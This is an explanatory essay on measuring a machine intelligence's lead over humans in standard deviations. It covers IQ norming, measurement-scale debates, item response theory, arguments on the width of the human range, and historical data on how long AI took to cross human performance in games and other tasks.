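# How far above human ability a machine intelligence might be, measured in standard deviations

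## Standard deviations, IQ and the spread of human ability

A standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely values spread around their average. Psychologists use it to place one person's intelligence relative to other people's, and some writers on artificial intelligence suggest that a future system might lie six, ten or a hundred standard deviations above the human average. They use these figures to specify how much smarter than humans a machine might be, which the word "superintelligence" (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) leaves open. Whether standard deviations can measure that gap depends on how the unit is set, and for intelligence, test publishers set it by testing a few thousand people.

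### The normal curve

If five adults are 160, 165, 170, 175 and 180 cm tall, their mean, or average, is 170 cm. The standard deviation (SD) is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The squared distances here are 100, 25, 0, 25 and 100, which average 50, so the SD is about 7.1 cm. Someone 184 cm tall is about two SDs above this group's mean, or "+2 SD". The same person would probably be below the mean for professional basketball players and so have a negative figure. An SD figure therefore needs a reference population, the group whose mean and SD are used to calculate it.

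Any set of numbers has an SD, whatever the shape of its distribution. Many human measurements, such as adult height within one sex, roughly follow the bell-shaped normal curve, with values clustered near the mean and fewer on either side. The curve's height z SDs from the mean is proportional to e^(−z²/2), so it falls slowly at first and then very fast. When a trait follows this curve, a value's distance from the mean in SDs determines how rare it is.

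| Distance above the mean | Rarity (this high or higher) | On the IQ scale | Expected among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 SD | 1 in 6 | 115 | 1.3 billion |
| +2 SD | 1 in 44 | 130 | 182 million |
| +3 SD | 1 in 741 | 145 | 10.8 million |
| +4 SD | 1 in about 31,600 | 160 | 253,000 |
| +5 SD | 1 in 3.5 million | 175 | 2,300 |
| +6 SD | 1 in a billion | 190 | 8 |

Each further standard deviation above the mean reduces the number of people by a larger factor. People at +2 SD are seven times as rare as those at +1 SD, while people at +6 SD are about 290 times as rare as those at +5 SD. The figures in the bottom rows are calculated from the curve rather than observed. If a trait followed the curve exactly, about eight living people would reach +6 SD, but no one has a sample large enough to show whether any mental ability follows it that far from the mean.

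### How test publishers make an IQ score

The first intelligence quotients really were quotients. Psychologists divided a child's mental age (the age at which the average child does equally well) by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so that a six-year-old who performed like an average nine-year-old scored 150. When people credit Einstein with an IQ near 200, they presumably have a ratio of this kind in mind, according to Ruf (2003), in *Use of the SB5 in the Assessment of High Abilities*, a bulletin from the publisher of the Stanford-Binet test. Modern tests work differently. Suppose a ten-year-old takes one:

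1. The examiner counts the correct answers. The child solves 41 of 60 items, and 41 is the raw score.
2. The publisher has already given the same items to a norming sample, a group that stands in for the reference population. A raw score of 41 beats 97.7% of the ten-year-olds in that sample.
3. On a normal curve, 97.7% of the area lies below +2 SD. The child therefore receives +2 SD.
4. The publisher moves this to a scale with mean 100 and SD 15, and the IQ is 100 + 15 × 2 = 130.

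In symbols, IQ = 100 + 15 × Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the share of the sample that the person outscores and Φ⁻¹ is the function that turns a share into a position on the normal curve. *Reliability and validity of the NeuroCognitive Performance Test, a web-based neuropsychological assessment* uses the same steps and describes them as the protocol of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. For a full intelligence test, publishers convert each subtest score separately, usually to a scale with a mean of 10 and an SD of 3, then add the converted scores and convert the sum.

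The bell shape of IQ scores comes from step 3. Raw scores often don't follow a bell curve. Lenhard, Lenhard and Gary (2019) explain in *Continuous norming of psychometric tests* that a test has a limited range of possible results, and the distribution can be lopsided because people bunch up at the top or bottom of it. The conversion removes the lopsidedness because it uses only ranks. A publisher could square every raw score, or take its logarithm, and every child would keep the same IQ. So the bell curve results from how IQs are reported, and it leaves open how ability itself is distributed. Some publishers instead assume that raw scores are already normal at each age, as they did for the 1981 edition of the Wechsler adult test, and compute the norms from the mean and SD alone.

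An IQ score depends on who is in the comparison group. Timmerman, De Bildt and Urban (2025) warn in *The GRoNC*, a set of reporting guidelines for test makers, that users often confuse the population a test is for with the population its scores are compared against. For an intelligence test, the latter is typically people of the same age in the same country. A ten-year-old and a forty-year-old who both have an IQ of 130 rank equally high among people their own age, but their performances are quite different. Scores also depend on when the comparison group was tested. Raw scores in many countries rose by the equivalent of about three IQ points per decade over the 20th century (the Flynn effect), and publishers reset the average to 100 each time they renew the norms.

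### Where the tests stop

Norming samples are small compared with the rarities in the table. The fifth edition of the Wechsler adult test, released in 2024 for ages 16 to 90, was normed on 2,020 people, according to Pearson's *WAIS-5 "By the numbers"* (2025). The fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet was normed on 4,800 people aged 2 to 85 and over, according to HMH's *Stanford-Binet Intelligence Scales* page. The best performer among all 4,800 would rank at about +3.5 SD, or an IQ of 153. But publishers rank people against their own age group, and in a group of 200, the size of each age cohort in the sample data that Lenhard and colleagues provide, the best performer ranks at only about +2.6 SD.

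Publishers fill the gap by fitting smooth curves across neighbouring ages and reading the high scores off the curves. These methods are weakest at the high scores that matter most here. Parametric methods assume that raw scores follow a particular distribution. When Lenhard and colleagues applied them to reading and vocabulary tests, the curves departed systematically from the data at the upper and lower ends.

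Tests also run out of hard items. If a person solves every item, the test can't measure how far their ability exceeds the level needed to do so. Because there are too few hard items and too few people to rank, standard IQ scores tend to stop between 150 and 160, Ruf writes, which is about +4 SD at most.

Publishers do offer higher figures. The Stanford-Binet has an "Extended IQ" from 161 to 225, and the Wechsler test for children has extended norms up to 210. *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Wechsler norms were made. Only 16 of the 2,200 children in the ordinary norming sample reached 150 on any of the test's many composite scores, so the team added 108 children whom psychologists had identified as highly gifted. Even in that group, the highest full-scale IQ under the new norms was 162, and the highest score on any composite was 180. By the normal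 curve, one child in 20 million should reach a full-scale IQ of 180, and one in about nine trillion should reach 210, which is many more people than have ever lived. An IQ of 210 is therefore an extrapolation beyond anyone tested, and doesn't correspond to a rank among real people.

High scores from old and new tests are also hard to compare. Form L-M, the last Stanford-Binet edition with ratio-type scores, produced far more high scores than a normal curve predicts, and a child who scored 145 on it should expect to score between 122 and 133 on the fifth edition. So an "IQ of 180" in the older literature on gifted children does not mean the same thing as +5.3 SD.

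### The g factor

Giving someone a single IQ score assumes that one number can sum up their performance on vocabulary, visual puzzles, memory for digits and much else. There is evidence that it can, at least partly. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects seemed unrelated. Mental tests show the same pattern. Factor analysis, which grew out of this observation, looks for a small number of hidden variables that would reproduce the correlations, and the g factor is the single variable that accounts for much of them. John Carroll's large 1993 reanalysis of earlier test data also found a general factor, with eight broad abilities such as reasoning and memory beneath it. Researchers have also found that IQ scores help predict job performance and income.

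Researchers disagree about what g is. Ruf cites the psychologist Arthur Jensen, a leading theorist of g, for the view that scientists have no agreed meaning for "intelligence", and notes a debate over whether g is a core element in people or an amalgam of several characteristics. The correlations are also far from perfect. The 108 gifted children in the Wechsler study averaged 141 on verbal comprehension and 113 on processing speed. Both figures are above 100, as one would expect from a general factor, but they are almost two SDs apart. Some of that gap is due to selection, since a group chosen for high scores on some tests will usually do less well on the rest. Factor analysis also depends on differences between people, so if everyone had identical abilities, it could not extract g, however high those abilities were.

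### What kind of scale IQ is

"Ten SDs above" is a statement about distance, and not every scale measures distance. The standard classification of scales comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), in which the Harvard psychologist Stevens sorted them by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning.

Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale because they show who beat whom but not by how much. Stevens's own example was the hardness of minerals. The numbers on an ordinal scale can be replaced by any others that keep the same order, so only statistics that depend on order, such as the median and percentiles, are strictly legitimate.

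Degrees Celsius form an interval scale. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, so means and SDs make sense. But the zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

Length is a ratio scale. It has a true zero, and two metres are twice one metre.

An SD needs at least an interval scale, one with equal steps, and "twice as intelligent" would need a ratio scale. Stevens listed intelligence scales among the ordinal ones and wrote that, strictly speaking, means and SDs "ought not to be used with these scales". He tolerated the practice because it often led to fruitful results, but he advised caution with the conclusions because such statistics are in error to the extent that the scale's steps are unequal. He also acknowledged that intelligence scales are meant to approximate interval scales, and that psychologists sometimes succeed in building an interval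 scale.

Alongside IQs, the Stanford-Binet reports "change-sensitive scores", which are intended to measure ability in equal steps. They rest on the Rasch model, in which a person's chance of solving an item depends only on the distance between the person's ability and the item's difficulty. The average score is 470 at age five and 500 at age ten, and it reaches 510 only a little after the sixteenth birthday. The typical child therefore gains three times as much in the five years before ten as in the six years after. IQs do not show this slowdown, because the average child scores 100 at every age. Each equal step on the scale multiplies the odds of solving an item by the same factor, but the model cannot establish whether these are also equal steps in intelligence.

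The weakness is tolerable when comparing people, because ranks give a school or clinic most of the information it needs. But if a machine outscores everyone, an ordinal scale can only place it above the top human score, so +6 SD and +60 SD describe it equally well.

### Who uses the unit for machines

Writers on superintelligence began using standard deviations early. In a 2015 discussion on a mailing list for futurists, one member calculated that an IQ of 1,000 corresponds to +60 SD and asked how smart the smartest of 10³⁰ humans would be. Lubkin (2015) replied in *What would an IQ of 500 or 1000 look like?* that human biology might have a maximum, in which case the smartest of 10³⁰ people would be no smarter than the smartest of 10¹², or that genetic combinations that have never occurred might produce abilities nobody knows anything about. On a normal curve, the smartest of 10³⁰ people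 would be at about +11.5 SD, far below +60.

Forecasters of AI takeoff, the period in which AI systems would speed up their own development, have a more practical use for SDs, because they need to express research skill as a number that they can enter into a model and multiply. Designers of AI tests want a human yardstick for systems that have little else in common, and some people have given AI systems IQ tests. An SD figure suits all of them because it has no unit of its own. A lead in chess, vocabulary or choosing experiments becomes the same sort of quantity, which one can average across tasks or extend along a trend line. A reader who remembers that +2 SD is the cleverest person in a large school class also has some feeling for its size.

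## Three meanings of "standard deviations above human"

The claim that a machine is ten SDs above humans can be based on any of three calculations. The rarity measure is based on the fraction of people who reach the machine's level. The fixed-unit distance is the machine's lead in a unit such as metres per second, divided by the human SD. The latent-trait distance is the machine's lead on a scale of unobserved ability, which is estimated from answers to test items using a statistical model. For most living people, the three can give similar results. Above the best people, they diverge or give no result.

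Running speed is a convenient test case because people agree on how to measure it. Suppose adults run at 5 m/s on average, with an SD of 1 m/s, and the machine is a car travelling at 50 m/s.

### Rarity

One can place runners by rarity, the way test publishers assign IQs, using the share of people who do at least as well. A runner whom only one person in 741 can match is at +3 SD. This method uses speeds only to rank people, so it also works for abilities that have no unit.

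Nobody runs at 50 m/s, so the share of people who are as fast as the car is zero. The normal curve never reaches zero, so no number of standard deviations corresponds to that share, and the car has no value by rarity. A moped at 13 m/s has no value either, although it is only a little faster than the best sprinters, so rarity can't distinguish the moped from the car.

This measure has a limit well below the ten or twenty SDs that people talk about. On a normal curve, the top person among 8 billion would be at about +6.3 SD, or an IQ of 195. Including the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would raise the limit only to about +6.7 SD. +10 SD corresponds to one person in 1.3 × 10²³, so it is well defined only if it makes sense to talk about a human population of that size.

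One proposed repair is to imagine such a population. Picture many extra Earths, each with 8 billion people who vary as we do, and ask how many Earths it would take before the best person on any of them matched the machine. Some AI forecasters state their estimates in this form. On the normal curve, the numbers are:

| Earths | Position of the best person |
|---|---|
| 1 | +6.3 SD |
| 100 | +7 SD |
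| 200,000 | +8 SD |
| 1.1 billion | +9 SD |
| 16 trillion | +10 SD |
| 4.5 × 10⁷⁸ | +20 SD |

The last row is comparable to common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The counts also depend heavily on the shape of the curve where nobody has any data. If the spread of ability near the top were 10% wider than the curve assumes, the number of Earths needed for the +10 SD performance would fall from 16 trillion to about 2.5 billion.

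A more basic objection is that biology limits human variation, however many Earths one draws. Muscles contract only so fast and legs can take only so much force. A trillion Earths might produce a sprinter somewhat faster than any of ours, but they would not produce one who runs at 50 m/s. The normal curve doesn't account for these limits, so it still gives an answer for the car, about 10⁴⁴² people.

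Lubkin, who suggested that intelligence might have such a maximum, also pointed to the bottom of the IQ scale. On the normal curve, an IQ of 15 should occur once in 137 million people and an IQ of 10 once in a billion. He thought it obvious that biology sets a floor near these scores and that it is pointless to give different scores to two people at that level. This is at most weak evidence for a maximum, because a brain can fail completely but nobody knows what a perfect one would be like.

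If the imagined people follow the curve forever, with no biological limits, the number of Earths only restates the SD figure, and the people on them are no longer much like humans. But with realistic limits, there may be no number of Earths large enough to produce someone that able.

### Distance in a fixed unit

The car's speed is 45 m/s above the human mean, and the human SD is 1 m/s, so the car is at +45 SD. In general, the distance is (x − μ) / σ, where x is the machine's performance and μ and σ are the human mean and SD in the same unit. The formula doesn't require human performance to be normally distributed, or any human to perform near the machine's level. For example, +10 SD is 15 m/s, which is a definite speed even though no one has ever run it. But the unit must apply to both people and machines, and it must stay the same size across the whole range, as metres per second do.

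Fixed-unit distance and rarity can give different values even for a human. Usain Bolt's top speed was about 12.3 m/s, which is +7.3 SD with the figures used here. By rarity he can't be above +6.3 SD, because there are only 8 billion people. If top speed followed a normal curve with this mean and SD, one person in seven trillion would run that fast. The two measures match only where the trait, in the chosen unit, follows a normal curve.

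The choice of unit also affects the result. If we measure the time taken to cover 100 metres instead of speed, the same runners average about 21 seconds, with an SD of about 5 seconds. The car takes 2 seconds, which puts it a little under +4 SD. No time can be shorter than zero, so nothing can exceed about +4.2 SD on this scale. If we use the logarithm of speed, which treats each doubling as an equal step, the car is at about +11 SD.

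So the same car is 4, 11 or 45 SDs above humans, and all three figures are correct. For running, the choice depends on what the number is for. Speed is the better measure of how far the car gets in an hour, and time of how long someone waits at the finish. Mental abilities rarely have a unit as good as any of these. We can count the words a person knows or the digits they can repeat, and chess has the Elo rating, which is based on game results, but good judgement has no accepted unit.

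### Distance on an unobserved ability

Now suppose that nobody has a stopwatch. A thousand people try to catch buses that pull away at various speeds, and the only data are a list of who caught which bus. A statistician can still recover a scale of running ability from this list by giving each runner an ability θ and each bus a difficulty b, and then adjusting these numbers until they reproduce the catches and misses as well as possible. In the Rasch model, the one behind the Stanford-Binet's change-sensitive scores, the chance of success is

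P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

This is the logistic curve. The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, 88% at two units and 99.3% at five. The unit is called a "logit" because θ − b equals the logarithm of the odds of success. The latent-trait distance is a runner's distance from the mean θ divided by the SD of all the runners' θ.

The car catches every bus, and a higher value of θ always fits a perfect record slightly better, so the model's best estimate of θ is infinite. A finite estimate requires targets fast enough for the car to miss some of them. It also requires bicycles and mopeds that catch some of the buses and some of the faster targets, because otherwise the difficulties of the old and new targets can't be put on the same scale.

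Even then, the result depends on how luck affects speed. If a stumble or a slow start slows a runner by the same number of metres per second at any speed, a logit is a fixed amount of speed and the car is at +45 SD. If it slows a runner by the same percentage, a logit is a fixed ratio of speeds and the car is at about +11 SD. The two assumptions make similar predictions for most runners, who run at between 4 and 6 m/s, so someone with data only on people could defend either number.

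As a latent-trait distance, "+10 SD" has a definite value only if the same ability determines success for both people and machines, the curve keeps its shape up to the machine's level, and the test includes items that the machine sometimes fails.

### Why IQ points may not be equal steps

IQ is a rarity measure, but people who extend it to machines often treat it as a distance. The argument against doing so runs as follows:

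1. "Ten SDs above" describes a distance only if each SD covers the same amount of ability.
2. Norming by rank keeps only the order of people's scores, and order does not determine amounts.
3. Equal steps on the normal curve would therefore be equal amounts of ability only if ability is a quantity and follows that curve.
4. Nobody has established that it is and does.

An IQ of 250 therefore represents a distance of no known size. The third premise also tacitly assumes that ability comes in amounts, as length does. When something comes in amounts, the gap between A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, and it makes sense to ask whether one gap is twice another. Army ranks have an order but don't work this way. A general outranks a colonel and a colonel outranks a major, but not by any amount of rank.

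Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, has argued for decades that his colleagues never checked which of these ability resembles. In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, Michell (2000) called a science pathological if its practitioners accept a hypothesis without seriously testing it and then ignore the fact that they haven't. He applied the term to psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, Michell (2008) still knew of no research programme that tested whether psychological attributes are quantities, and no body of evidence that they are.

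He blamed this partly on Stevens, who had defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules. Under that definition, any scoring rule is a measurement, whether or not there is a quantity to measure. Michell also argued that psychometricians read Stevens's theory of scales backwards. The structure of the attribute should determine which transformations make sense, but psychometricians routinely apply linear transformations to test scores, such as rescaling them to a mean of 100, and they concluded from this that the scores must form an interval scale.

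*Thorndike's Credo* traces the habit to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's 1918 maxim that everything exists in some amount and so can be measured. Psychometricians inferred from this that "all ordered attributes are quantitative", a step that Michell calls the psychometrician's fallacy. Army ranks, for example, are ordered but not quantitative.

Michell also thinks that psychologists had motives for the error, since measurement brought them scientific prestige and research grants. Those motives may explain why they didn't test the hypothesis, but they don't affect whether it is true. His main charge is that evidence is missing, which also leaves open the possibility that ability is a quantity. In a later work, which *Psychology as a Natural Science* quotes, he went further and called it most plausible that such attributes are "merely ordinal", with "impure differences of degree". Roughly,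 a more able person may differ from a less able one in kind as well as in amount, for instance by using a method the other lacks. If so, no improvement in testing will produce equal steps.

### The reply from item response theory

The Rasch model belongs to a family of models called item response theory. Defenders of item response theory say it can do what rank norming can't, because it uses how often people of a given ability fail a given item, as well as who beats whom. Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) made this case against Michell in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*. They accepted his criticism of the older classical test theory, which defines a person's true score as the average over an infinite series of independent tests. Nobody can run such a series, so no data could contradict the definition. But item response models make predictions that can fail, and researchers regularly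 reject them for fitting badly.

They also argued that the Rasch model is close to what Michell had asked for. His preferred test of whether an attribute is a quantity comes from additive conjoint measurement, a theory that Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964. Suppose that success depends on a person's ability plus the easiness of the item, and that:

- Ann does at least as well on item 2 as Ben does on item 1.
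- Ben does at least as well on item 3 as Cal does on item 2.

Then Ann must do at least as well on item 3 as Cal does on item 1, because adding the two inequalities cancels out Ben and item 2. This check, called double cancellation, uses only comparisons of better and worse, but results that were merely ordered could fail it. The Rasch model has the same additive structure but includes random error. Borsboom and Mellenbergh consider the error necessary because real people sometimes miss easy items and solve hard ones.

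They conceded that no one can test directly whether an ability is a quantity. Checking a model against data tests that assumption together with two others, that a single ability drives the answers and that the logistic curve has the right shape. In their view, all science works this way, since researchers never test a hypothesis in isolation.

Good fit did not persuade Michell. Test builders usually start with a large pool of items and drop those that fit badly, so the remaining items fit because they were chosen to. He wrote that, with enough effort, one could assemble items to fit any model. His example was Louis Guttman's strict model, in which a person solves every item up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it.

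Guttman's model also shows that the equal steps come from random error. It has no random error, so it can only rank people and items. The Rasch model derives distances entirely from errors, for instance from the difference between a 73% and an 88% success rate. A machine that solves every item makes no errors, so its results give no information about distance.

The equal steps are partly a convention, too. If we let A = e^θ and D = e^b, the Rasch formula becomes P = A / (A + D), which gives exactly the same probability for every person and every item, so no set of answers could be evidence for one scale over the other. But a machine 10 SDs above the mean in θ is about 10,000 SDs above the mean in A, if θ follows a normal curve with an SD of one logit. Physicists have a similar freedom with length, and they settle it by laying rods end to end, so that two equal rods make twice the length of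 one. Test items have no comparable operation.

For items that some people pass and others fail, a well-fitting Rasch scale is still a better basis than IQ for comparing gaps. Each step on the scale corresponds to a fixed change in the odds of success, and the scale has been checked against data that could have shown a poor fit. Neither advantage extends far above the human range. Take an item 10 logits harder than one an average adult can solve half the time, and assume again that the human SD is one logit. An average adult would solve it about once in 22,000 attempts, and the ablest person alive about once in 40. If the item is multiple choice with four options, blind guessing succeeds once in four, so almost nothing could be learned about its difficulty from human answers. Test builders would have to calibrate it on machines, which assumes that machines find the same items hard as people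 do, and for the same reasons.

### An IQ of 6,455

Even with a valid score, we might not know much about what a machine can do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks us to suppose that "a certain future AI will have an IQ of 6,455: then what?" He argues that we would have no idea what the AI could actually do. An IQ of 6,455 is about +424 SD on the standard scale, so rare that we would expect to find one such person only in a population whose size is a number with almost 39,000 digits.

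His reason was that IQ scores are informative only because we know how they correlate with practical outcomes. People with an IQ of 130 are more likely than people with an IQ of 90 to excel in school and do well in demanding jobs. Researchers learned this by following people, and they have no such data for an IQ of 6,455. Bostrom wrote that the AI might not even have the general intelligence of a normal adult, because it could be a bundle of special-purpose algorithms that solve typical test questions extremely efficiently and do little else. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* similarly argues that an excellent result on an IQ test does not justify assuming broad abilities beyond it.

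This objection is separate from the one about equal steps. Even if psychologists proved that IQ points are equal amounts of ability in people, we would know no more about what Bostrom's AI could do. A score that only ranked systems would still be useful if we knew what systems at each rank could do. Bostrom thought Elo ratings no more useful here than IQ scores, since they measure how often a superintelligence would win at chess, which is not what we want to know. He instead listed strategically important tasks, such as hacking, planning and technology research, and asked whether a system has the skills to succeed at them.

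## How wide the human range is and how much lies above it

The SD of men's height is about 7 cm, so a giraffe 5.5 m tall is more than 50 SD above the average man. The number is so large because human heights cover only a small part of the range of animal heights. If human intelligence covers a similarly small part of the range of possible intelligence, a machine could be 50 SD above the human average and still be far below the limit. But if humans cover most of that range, even +10 SD might be impossible.

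### The village idiot and Einstein

The best-known argument that humans cover only a small part of the range of possible intelligence comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* draws two lines. The first runs from "village idiot" to Einstein, which is how people usually picture the scale of intelligence. On the second, the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, and the line continues far to the right.

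His main premise is that all people share one brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he compares any genetic differences between them to "engine tweaks". Their brains differ far less from each other than from a chimpanzee's. The gap between Einstein and the village idiot is therefore tiny within the range of possible brain designs, and it looks large to us only because we never deal socially with any other kind of mind.

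When Yudkowsky showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, told him that it seemed wrong and that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky put the disagreement down to culture, since he had read about planet-sized computer brains at the age of twelve, and admitted that this was generalising from fiction. His more serious reason for expecting a lot of room above Einstein is that the brain evolved for hunting deer and arguing over the meat, and the ability to do physics is a side effect. A person needs full concentration, with trillions of synapses firing, to multiply two three-digit numbers in their head. And if an important insight takes five minutes, someone awake for sixteen hours a day has time for 5,760 a month, far more than anyone has.

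The weak point is the inference from similar brain design to similar ability. A mouse also has a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so a list of shared parts would put the mouse next to Einstein too. A small change in design can also make a large difference to performance. A car with a snapped timing belt, for example, has almost the same design as a working car but doesn't run. The comparison with chimpanzees is better evidence, but its result depends on the task. The village idiot is close to Einstein and far from the chimpanzee at holding a conversation, but the idiot and the chimpanzee would both score zero at discovering general relativity.

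Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, added an argument from evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence were not getting exponentially harder to find as our ancestors approached the human level. That makes a limit just above human ability less likely, although he called the comparison "incredibly oversimplified". He also set out the opposing case, in which most interesting problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance. If that is right, there may still be plenty of room above human ability, but each further gain would be harder to achieve.

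### Evidence that people differ a great deal

*The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, argues that the human range is substantial compared with the space below it. Some people can't do a given task at all, and the group's impression is that others have every level of ability between that and the world champion's. The best people are also often many times better than mediocre ones. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. The fastest runners cover a mile four times as fast as mediocre ones, although their bodies have nearly the same design.

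Some of this evidence is of little use for judging the size of the human range. The Putnam's organisers choose problems hard enough to separate the best students, so many zeros are likely even if the students are close in ability. Ratios of output can also exaggerate differences in ability. Shockley pointed out that if research takes eight separate skills and one scientist is 50% better than another at each, he will produce about 25 times as much. In the 1930s David Wechsler, who devised the Wechsler intelligence tests, collected measurements of many physical and mental abilities. He found that the best people were mostly no more than about three times as good as the worst, leaving out the most extreme person in a thousand at each end. AI Impacts concedes that tenfold gaps may be uncommon and may come from learning or from traits other than general ability.

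AI Impacts says its page does not address how far above the human level intelligence could extend. Even if its argument is right and Einstein is far from the mouse, both could still be near the left end of Yudkowsky's line.

AI Impacts suggests that nearly identical brains perform so differently because of harmful mutations. New ones enter the population in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so everyone carries some. If they impair thinking, people will differ noticeably in ability, whether or not a healthy brain is easy to improve. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but this doesn't show that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would make it better. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) takes up this explanation as it tries to reconcile the force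 of Yudkowsky's argument with the decades that computers have needed to get from mediocre to excellent human performance.

### How long machines took to cross the range

If the gap in ability between weak and excellent humans is tiny, a machine that matches the weak ones should match the excellent ones soon afterwards. Researchers at AI Impacts have worked out when machines reached each level on several tasks.

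| Task | Weak human level | Top human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (high professional) | about 21 |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | 1996 (just below expert) | 2016 | about 20 |
| Naming objects in photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures a period that starts with a program that may have played at a beginner's rating of 800, though nobody can trace that figure to a source. The period ends with the program Rybka, whose rating of 2902 exceeded the best human's 2851. If it ended with Deep Blue's match victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997 instead, it would be 40 years long. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* uses the same history to argue that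 machines cross the human range slowly.

The dates for Go come from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). In May 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. By October, a newer version was winning 89 games out of 100 against the version that beat him.

Draughts is the only game here with a known limit. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* says AI finished crossing the human range in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before illness forced him to withdraw. In 2007, researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so no program can do better than draw against a perfect opponent, although it could still get better at beating imperfect ones. Nobody knows of a comparable limit in chess.

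AI may not have fully crossed the human range in StarCraft. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, notes that DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional but did not show that it was better than the best, and that the comparison depends on how fast the machine is allowed to issue commands. Johnson (2018), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, says the crossing took about ten years for detecting this eye disease, but the dates on the page are twenty years apart. The 1996 program was already close to the experts. It caught 88% of cases, against an average of 82% for ophthalmologists, but correctly cleared only 84% of healthy patients, against their 95%. Those twenty years therefore cover only the last part of the range.

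Programs crossed the human range quickly at classifying photographs, but this is also the case with the poorest human data. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based its untrained level on five people, who had five guesses per image and were wrong between 11% and 26% of the time. It based its trained level on the better of two annotators, who was wrong 5.1% of the time. The error rate of the winning programs fell from 15.3% in 2012 to 4.5% in 2015. Few people practise this task, so nobody knows how well a real champion would do, and the true human range may be wider.

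Machines have since moved quickly through the human range in competition mathematics too. In 2021, a few people were tested on MATH, a new collection of contest problems. A doctoral student in computer science who did not especially like mathematics solved about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90%. Google's Minerva model reached 50% in 2022 and OpenAI's o1 about 95% in 2024, so machines went from just above the student's score to just above the medallist's in little more than two years. At the Olympiad itself, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points out of 42 in 2024, one point short of a gold medal. They needed up to three days for a problem, and people had to translate the problems into a formal language for them. In 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, exactly the gold threshold, working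 in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. Some of the human contestants solved the sixth problem, but neither model did.

The pace of progress greatly affects how soon a machine could reach a given SD figure. Suppose that the range from weak to top human performance covers eight SDs, from −2 to +6, and that progress continues at the same rate above it. At the pace of chess, one SD takes about six years, and a machine needs another 61 years to get ten SDs beyond the best human. At the pace of ImageNet, one SD takes four and a half months, and the same lead takes less than four years. Large SD figures are easy to reach if the human range is narrow, because each SD is a small step, but if the range is wide, they are hard to reach and ten SDs would be an enormous lead.

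Those who think the human range is narrow can argue that the gap between a beginner and a champion at chess is mostly due to practice. Most beginners would improve greatly with years of training, so the gap between equally trained people is much smaller than the one machines took 49 years to cross. AI Impacts accepts that general intelligence may behave differently from its examples for this reason, and that most of those examples are board games. Those who think the range is wide can argue that the time a crossing takes also depends on spending. Companies put far more money and computing power into language models after 2020 than anyone ever put into draughts, so a two-year crossing may still have taken a lot of work. AI Impacts adds that past crossings are a weaker guide to timing if future progress comes by a different route, such as AI systems that improve themselves.

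### A genetic argument for +100 SD

The physicist Stephen Hsu tried to estimate the upper limit of human intelligence in *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, a 2014 article in the magazine *Nautilus*. Thousands of genetic variants each raise or lower intelligence slightly, and everyone inherits a random mix of them. Hsu argued that a person with the favourable version of every variant might be about 100 standard deviations above average.

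The calculation treats each variant as a coin toss in which heads adds one point of ability. With N coins, the average person gets N/2 heads. Each coin lands half a point from its own mean, so its variance (the square of its SD) is 1/4. The variances of independent coins add up to N/4, so the SD of the total is √N/2. A person with all heads is N/2 above the mean, and

(N/2) / (√N/2) = √N

With four coins, the mean number of heads is 2 and the SD is 1, so four heads is 2 SD above the mean. With 100 coins, the SD is 5 and all heads is 10 SD above the mean. With 10,000 coins, the SD is 50 and all heads is 100 SD above the mean. The maximum grows faster than the SD because most of the heads and tails cancel out in ordinary people.

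Hsu wrote that 100 SDs corresponds to more than 1,000 IQ points. At 15 points per SD, the figure is 1,500 points, or an IQ of 1,600, though he doubted that IQ scores mean anything that high. More realistic assumptions can raise or lower the maximum. People carry two copies of each gene, and counting each copy as a coin gives 20,000 coins and a maximum of +141 SD. If genes account for only half the variance in IQ and environment for the rest, the SD is larger by a factor of √2 and the maximum returns to +100 SD. If the sizes of the genetic effects also follow an exponential distribution, with many small effects and a few large ones, the maximum falls to about +71 SD.

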